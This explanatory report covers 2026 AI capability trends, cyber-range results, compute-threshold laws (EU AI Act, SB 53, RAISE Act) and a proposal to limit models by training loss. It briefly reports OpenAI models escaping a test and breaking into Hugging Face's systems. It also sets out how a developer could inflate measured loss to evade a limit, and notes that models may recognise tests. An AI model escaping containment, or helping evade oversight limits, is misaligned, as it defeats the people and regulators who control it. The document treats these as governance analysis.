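The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. If every human time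 is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate is unaffected. The rate would change if METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth in the easier range may make progress look faster than it was.

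A more basic doubt is whether these tasks represent ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from models' scores on a general index, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Real projects are also messier than test tasks, which come with clear instructions and a way to check the result. A 27-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace a person for three days of work.

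### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers a wider range of tests than METR's tasks. Indices of this kind estimate one ability number for each model and a difficulty for each question or test. For a mathematics index on a comparable scale, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the probability of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and s is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. With s = 1, a model three units below the difficulty succeeds about 5% of the time, and one three units above it about 95%. A steady rise in ability therefore produces a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish on each question. With questions of many difficulties, some are always in the fast part, and the index keeps rising steadily.

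In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past data and compared how accurately each predicted results up to six months ahead. On three of four measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecast. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on single measures, so the data are not enough to determine a precise rate.

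The three measures that showed a speed-up were the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up. Models had only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

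Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 6 for earlier models. Extending the earlier trend to June 2026 gives about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The reasoning-model trend gives 162 for the same date, but Epoch fitted it to data that included Fable 5, so the next record score is a more useful test. By the end of August, that trend had reached 165 and no model had beaten Fable 5.

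Even with a stable trend, the prediction is quite imprecise. The 90% interval for a record-setting model in June 2026 ran from 159 to 167, a range equal to about seven months of progress.

### Jumps in hacking ability

Cyberattack tests in 2026 show how much a single ability can differ from these averages. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

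A model is seven months ahead if the existing trend would have reached its level seven months later. On the ECI, that lead would require a score about 8 points above the trend line. In June, the upper end of Epoch's 90% interval was 5 points above the line, so a seven-month lead on this general index would be surprising. The Mythos jump was in a narrower skill, where larger deviations are less unusual.

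That April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak point built in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both of these OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

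*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs. The costs and times below are medians for successful runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help, starting with network access but no login details. They succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions.

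Several conditions made this easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection but no human or AI responding to alarms. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were also off. On the other hand, the network lacked the old systems and careless users of a real company, and AISI thought better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

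The institute's own expectations were wrong. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Threshold or steep curve

Going from no successes to twelve out of twelve looks like a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol was released in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about four months later, which is enough time for time horizons to double about once. On the simple time-horizon curve with b = 1, one doubling would raise a 10% success rate to only about 18%, so the average trend alone cannot explain the Zero Energy result.

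But a curve averaged over many tasks is flatter than the curve for any one of them. For example, one model might always solve five of ten tasks that each take a person eight hours and never solve the other five, while its successor always solves those five and one more. The average rises from 50% to 60%, but success on the sixth task goes from 0% to 100%. Zero Energy is a single task that AISI ran repeatedly, so its success rate should change much more sharply than the average. Success also requires a long series of steps, with no credit for nearly finishing, which can hide a great deal of earlier progress.

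Faster progress makes such a curve look even more abrupt. When horizons doubled every seven months, the horizons of models released four months apart differed by a factor of about 1.5. At the rate of late 2026, they differ by a factor of 2.2. Two successive models are therefore more likely to fall on opposite sides of a steep rise, with no model in between to show its shape.

The difference between the two successful models gives some support to the steep-curve explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did, so performance was still improving after the success rate had reached its maximum. No comparable information exists for the period before success. Knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in each attempt, and whether it would succeed with more time or partial help, would show whether it was close to succeeding. If it was, AISI could use the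 same measurements to predict success on its next network. If it had made no progress, even a detailed test of the older model would have given little warning.

Forecasters could not have got that warning from broad trends either. On Epoch's trend line, the best model of mid-November would score about 168 on the ECI, 7 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. To convert that score into a probability of solving Zero Energy, a forecaster would have needed an S-curve for that particular network, but no model had yet succeeded on it.

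## Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute

Nobody can reliably forecast what a new model will be able to do, so lawmakers have looked for a simpler way to decide which models need oversight. The European Union, California and New York all chose training compute. Each set a number of operations above which a developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting accidents to the government. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one used in California and New York.

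### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and with similar methods a larger run usually produces a more capable model.

Compute is expensive too, which keeps most small companies and universities outside the rules. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, reaches 40% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then use about 29,000 chips for 100 days and cost about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million, and one of 10²³ about $140,000.

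California has written similar reasons into law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, when the state reviews its definitions, it must aim for definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but the third less well, because outsiders usually have to estimate it.

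The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

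### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition includes no compute figure, but the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, supplied one in guidelines in July 2025. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, trained with 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, would qualify. A model that only transcribes speech would not, even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

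The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those that match the most advanced models in ability. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Since developers reserve their chips in advance, they can know this well before training ends.

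A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as benchmark results, the quality of the training data and the number of users.

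Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a new model above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company cannot find out the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the threshold that applies, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this.

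It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume it doesn't. The Act's duties apply when a company places a model on the EU market, but its preamble exempts internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights in the EU. A model that helps to build the next commercial model could arguably fail the first condition.

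### California and New York

California's legislature first tried to regulate large models in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also covers fine-tuned versions that exceed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

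A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. It applies to "frontier developers", who include anyone who has started to train a model above the threshold, according to the National Law Review. The strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

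California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

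Legislators removed several provisions from SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding all models below the compute threshold. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology now recommends changes for the legislature to make, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

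New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate test for distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model. It applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the computation had cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to SB 53.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
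|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Company test for the main duties | None | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
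| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature | The legislature |

Illinois has since passed a law on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the state checks what they disclose. On that view, too high a threshold has a second drawback, because the state learns nothing about the models below it.

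### How to count the operations

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the choice of threshold matters. By the 6ND formula, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of this size.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying chip-hours by the speed the chips achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for this model and said its chips reached about 40% of their peak speed in training. This gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% more than the formula gives. The Commission's guidelines accept either method, provided the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

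An error of that size doesn't change Llama's status, but it can matter for a model close to a threshold. The formula, which covers only pretraining, gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3% below the EU's threshold. The EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a further 3 × 10²³ FLOP would put the model over it. DeepSeek's post-training, with its separate specialist models, could easily have taken that much.

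Kimi K3's model card omits the number of training tokens. The model would cross 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than its predecessor's total.

SB 53 also counts compute used after pretraining, including for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an existing model. This matters more than it did in 2023, when reinforcement learning used a small share of the compute. Models now often make many long attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, and generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, not counting any training on the result.

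Neither law adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic. A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each multiplication counts as one operation, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach the threshold at about half the cost. SB 53 does count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so developers can't avoid it by switching to integers.

### How a fixed threshold ages

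Better training methods reduce the compute needed for any given result. If they improve by a factor of g each year, a result that once needed C₀ operations needs

C = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. With a threefold yearly improvement, a result that needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶/27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, three years later. A model with the same abilities would then be below even the EU's threshold. The outcome depends heavily on the rate. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han measured for published methods, the figure after three years is 1.5 × 10²⁵, and at the rumoured tenfold rate it is 10²³.

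A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. When EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4 and very few other models above that level. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives this widening scope as the reason for California's yearly review.

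These two effects call for opposite corrections. Regulators would have to raise the threshold as budgets grow to keep the rules focused on a few leading companies, but lower it to keep them focused on a fixed level of ability. If methods improve threefold each year, the second correction would mean lowering the threshold by a factor of ten about every two years. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for the Commission to change its figure, but does not specify which correction should take priority.

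### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute went into training the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

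McCandlish concluded that compute is a less reliable measure of how advanced a model is than people had expected, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He expects abilities to improve faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He thinks compute is still essential to that research, but that rules should also depend on what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

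This is good evidence that a 10²⁶ threshold misses some very capable models, because a company has little reason to invent a figure that supports stricter rules for itself. It is weaker evidence about the most capable models, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's thread, thinks Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10²⁶. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

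Training one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but it must publish a report at release only for frontier models. Anthropic would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to publish one for a Claude model below that threshold, however capable it was.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Nesov had estimated the training compute of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and lowered his estimate after reading McCandlish's statement. The only earlier public figure was vague. In early 2025 Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison reproduced, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that later models would be much bigger. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

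Several commenters were more worried about international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI development rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners assumed, a secret project could use a smaller cluster, which would be harder to find. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient. If so, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

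### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 had already raised doubts about the scope of SB 53. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

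McCandlish attributes this gap to the sole reliance on a compute threshold. The statute partly supports that view, since the text published by Counsel Stack only encourages developers to report incidents that involve models below the threshold. But the definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception of the developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers might not have had to report a break-in that injured nobody, however much compute was used to train the model, so lowering the threshold may not be enough to cover similar incidents.

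### The case for 10²⁵

Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, according to IT之家. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. If methods improve threefold each year, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets about two years of progress, but more than three years have passed since the Biden order.

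The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that 10²⁵ is too low. In October 2026 he criticized a draft federal bill by Anthropic that used this figure, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The cost of reaching that threshold partly supports his warning. It is about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford, and it will fall as chips improve.

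How much harm this would do depends on what happens to a model after it crosses the threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Most startups' models would presumably not be blocked, but the companies would still have to pay for the assessment. A revenue or spending test would remove that cost for small companies.

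### Compute as a first filter

The fullest critique of compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere. Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a threshold fixed in advance is likely to miss risky models. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B a year later.

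The two models differ less in training compute than in parameters. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. A fivefold reduction in under a year is still enough to make a fixed threshold out of date quite quickly.

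In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself would then decide what happens next. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and say that it should not determine which safety measures a developer must take. But no other measure they consider is related to ability, hard to evade and as easy to calculate before training.

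Much of Hooker's case is compatible with this. If the filter catches a harmless model, further tests can clear it at moderate cost. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a more serious problem, because nobody is required to test it. Anthropic's disclosure shows that leading models can fall below the threshold, which strengthens Hooker's argument. The EU partly addresses this problem by allowing the Commission to designate models below 10²⁵. SB 53 gives no official a similar power, although ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

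Distillation can produce a capable model while keeping its training compute below a threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large reasoning model R1. The version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass over them would have taken only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain the original model, so the total is well below 10²⁵. DeepSeek's training also took far less than a third of the original compute, so DeepSeek would not count as the provider of a new model under the EU's guidelines.

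Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would be difficult. A developer may not know how much compute another company's model took, and AI-written text is now so common on the web that nearly every new model's total would include some compute from older models. New York's original test avoided these problems by using the cost of the distillation itself, but its $5 million threshold would have missed a distillation as small as DeepSeek's.

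Developers can also improve results by using more compute when they run a model. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts and software can recognize a success. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 99.4% for 100. The model's training compute is the same in each case. Hacking fits this pattern fairly well, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #172*, recommends that companies' own safety policies account for the compute used to run a model and that testers measure abilities at several amounts of it. A legal threshold could hardly include this compute, because the total depends on what users do after release.

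Hooker recommends combining compute with other measures of risk and letting thresholds change over time, for example by covering the top share of each year's models. Such a threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But it would rise as developers used more training compute, so it would not address newer models that match the abilities of older ones with less compute.

### Rules aimed at companies

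Governments could instead regulate the company rather than the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks come from how a developer works, including how it protects its models and what it does with them before release. Rules that apply above a set level of company spending on AI research would cover all of these practices. They would also avoid disputes over which computing operations count toward which model, and a company could not escape them by distilling a large model into a smaller one.

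The revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are a limited version of this idea, because they apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of capacity, since a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. A ballot measure proposed in California tried to cover such cases. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the measure's test would combine company size, judged by factors such as valuation, capital raised or spending, with a level of capability set by a new state commission.

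SB 27, a Californian bill introduced on 8 December 2026, combines a spending test with a low compute threshold. It would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Few startups could meet the spending test, which answers much of Sacks's objection to the lower compute threshold. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

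SB 27 would also use compute in a new way, by limiting the share of a company's computing capacity that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The company couldn't use a new model to automate that research for a set period after the model's last change. These limits cover the activity that McCandlish expects to drive progress, which counting the operations in a single training run doesn't measure.

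A test based on the company also leaves a gap, because a small company could train or modify a dangerous model while spending far less than $1 billion. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to develop its own successors.

A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No one had formally introduced the bill in Congress by early December.

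## The proposal to limit models by their loss

Better training methods lower a model's loss just as larger training runs do, so a limit on loss would account for them, while a compute threshold does not. When OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, Pachocki proposed that leading developers agree on such limits. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that loss is informative but should not be the only basis for a limit. Other researchers would prefer to limit the compute that companies use for AI research.

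### Common limits

Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under the proposal, developers would make two commitments. They would agree on how to test the next generation of models, and on what to disclose about them, by the time anyone first uses them. They would also set "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, when they would set another limit.

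Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor checks the steps a reasoning model writes out for signs of bad behaviour.

The argument for using loss starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can store a token that a model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor can compress a text more. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code is equivalent to about 1.10 bits per token. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression. Loss would measure that progress whether human researchers or AI systems made it.

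According to overfeed.news, OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's aims to work less well by then, because models will more often recognize that they are being tested.

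OpenAI's unreleased model had already reached a loss of 0.732 in November. If the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 and no floor on the loss, reaching 0.70 would take 2.4 times as much effective compute, and reaching 0.68 would take 4.4 times as much.

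The range is a guess based on recent progress. Earlier experiments with small models give the idea some support, because scores on some tests began to rise at a particular loss, but nobody could have named those thresholds in advance. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's curve.

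*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, loss is only distantly related to the tests developers act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The proposal also doesn't specify a value for the first limit or who would enforce it. On the day of publication, several OpenAI employees said the proposal was not meant as a specific rule.

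### Gains at a fixed loss

The most serious weakness is probably that loss does not account for post-training. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This version combines public and internal benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The scores below are from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

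| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released eleven months apart, with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained about 14 points a year on its own version of the score, and at that rate a 22-point rise would take about a year and a half. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

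Anthropic's models show a smaller gain of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a minimum for what a model can do but not a maximum.

Ivanov estimated how fast such gains accumulate, using the 19 open-weight reasoning models described earlier. The estimate comes from fitting a simple formula:

score = a − bL + ct

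Here L is the base model's loss, adjusted for its tokenizer, t is the release date of the finished model, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores. The constant c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. Models with the same loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the open frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

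If the result also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A level of ability that would otherwise take a year to reach would then take about 23 months, with an interval of 16 to 34 months.

Ivanov is unsure whether it holds. Under a limit, companies would put more of their effort into post-training, which could make gains at a fixed loss faster than in the past. But post-training may depend on better base models, in which case the gains would eventually slow. Some of the open models' gains may also have come from training on the output of stronger closed models, which the limit would also cover. OpenAI's record shows how much the rate can vary. A limit just below 0.90 would not have slowed the company's progress on the index between GPT-4o and o3.

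Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could probably build more capable models despite the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would also need other rules, but that a limit on loss would be better than no limit.

### Making a loss look worse

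Developers usually want good results on a test, but under this limit they would benefit from bad ones. Larsen and colleagues and Ivanov both give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the average loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, since it could solve most problems without that letter.

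A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text contain a Z, and a developer trains its model to give each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each one adds 20.7 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.20. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.90, about the same as GPT-4o.

An auditor could detect this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model briefly on ordinary text to see whether its loss drops sharply. Larsen and colleagues recommend both checks, but think some cases would still be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden ones, even though either could worsen its score on ordinary next-token prediction. Hiding part of the text helps small models learn more from limited data,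 so an auditor could not treat it as evidence of cheating.

Critics disagree about whether loss is easier to game than other measures. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately raising the loss would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. Kaplan disagrees about at least one alternative, the ECI. In the passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, he accepts that companies could game it too, but at greater cost.

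Kaplan's comparison is plausible because the ECI measures a finished model. To lower its score, a developer has to make the model fail at useful tasks, or teach it to fail only during tests. But a developer can raise the loss on a known text while leaving the product almost unchanged. Keeping the test text secret would help, but would not stop a trick that raises the loss on all text, such as making the model avoid one letter.

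### Different tokenizers and an unknown floor

Davidmanheim objects that a limit on loss per token would treat OpenAI and Anthropic differently, because Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word. If it produced 30% more tokens and the limit were 0.70, an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.70 on a file would have just reached the limit, while an Anthropic model that predicted the file equally well would have a loss of 0.54 and appear to be far past it.

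OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy, and dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this problem. Larsen and colleagues add that an independent body could quite easily create a shared test text. The limit would then need a new value, since 0.68–0.70 applies only to OpenAI's private code and tokenizer. Ivanov's results suggest that a common scale could work, because one formula fitted models from several developers well once the losses were adjusted for tokenizers.

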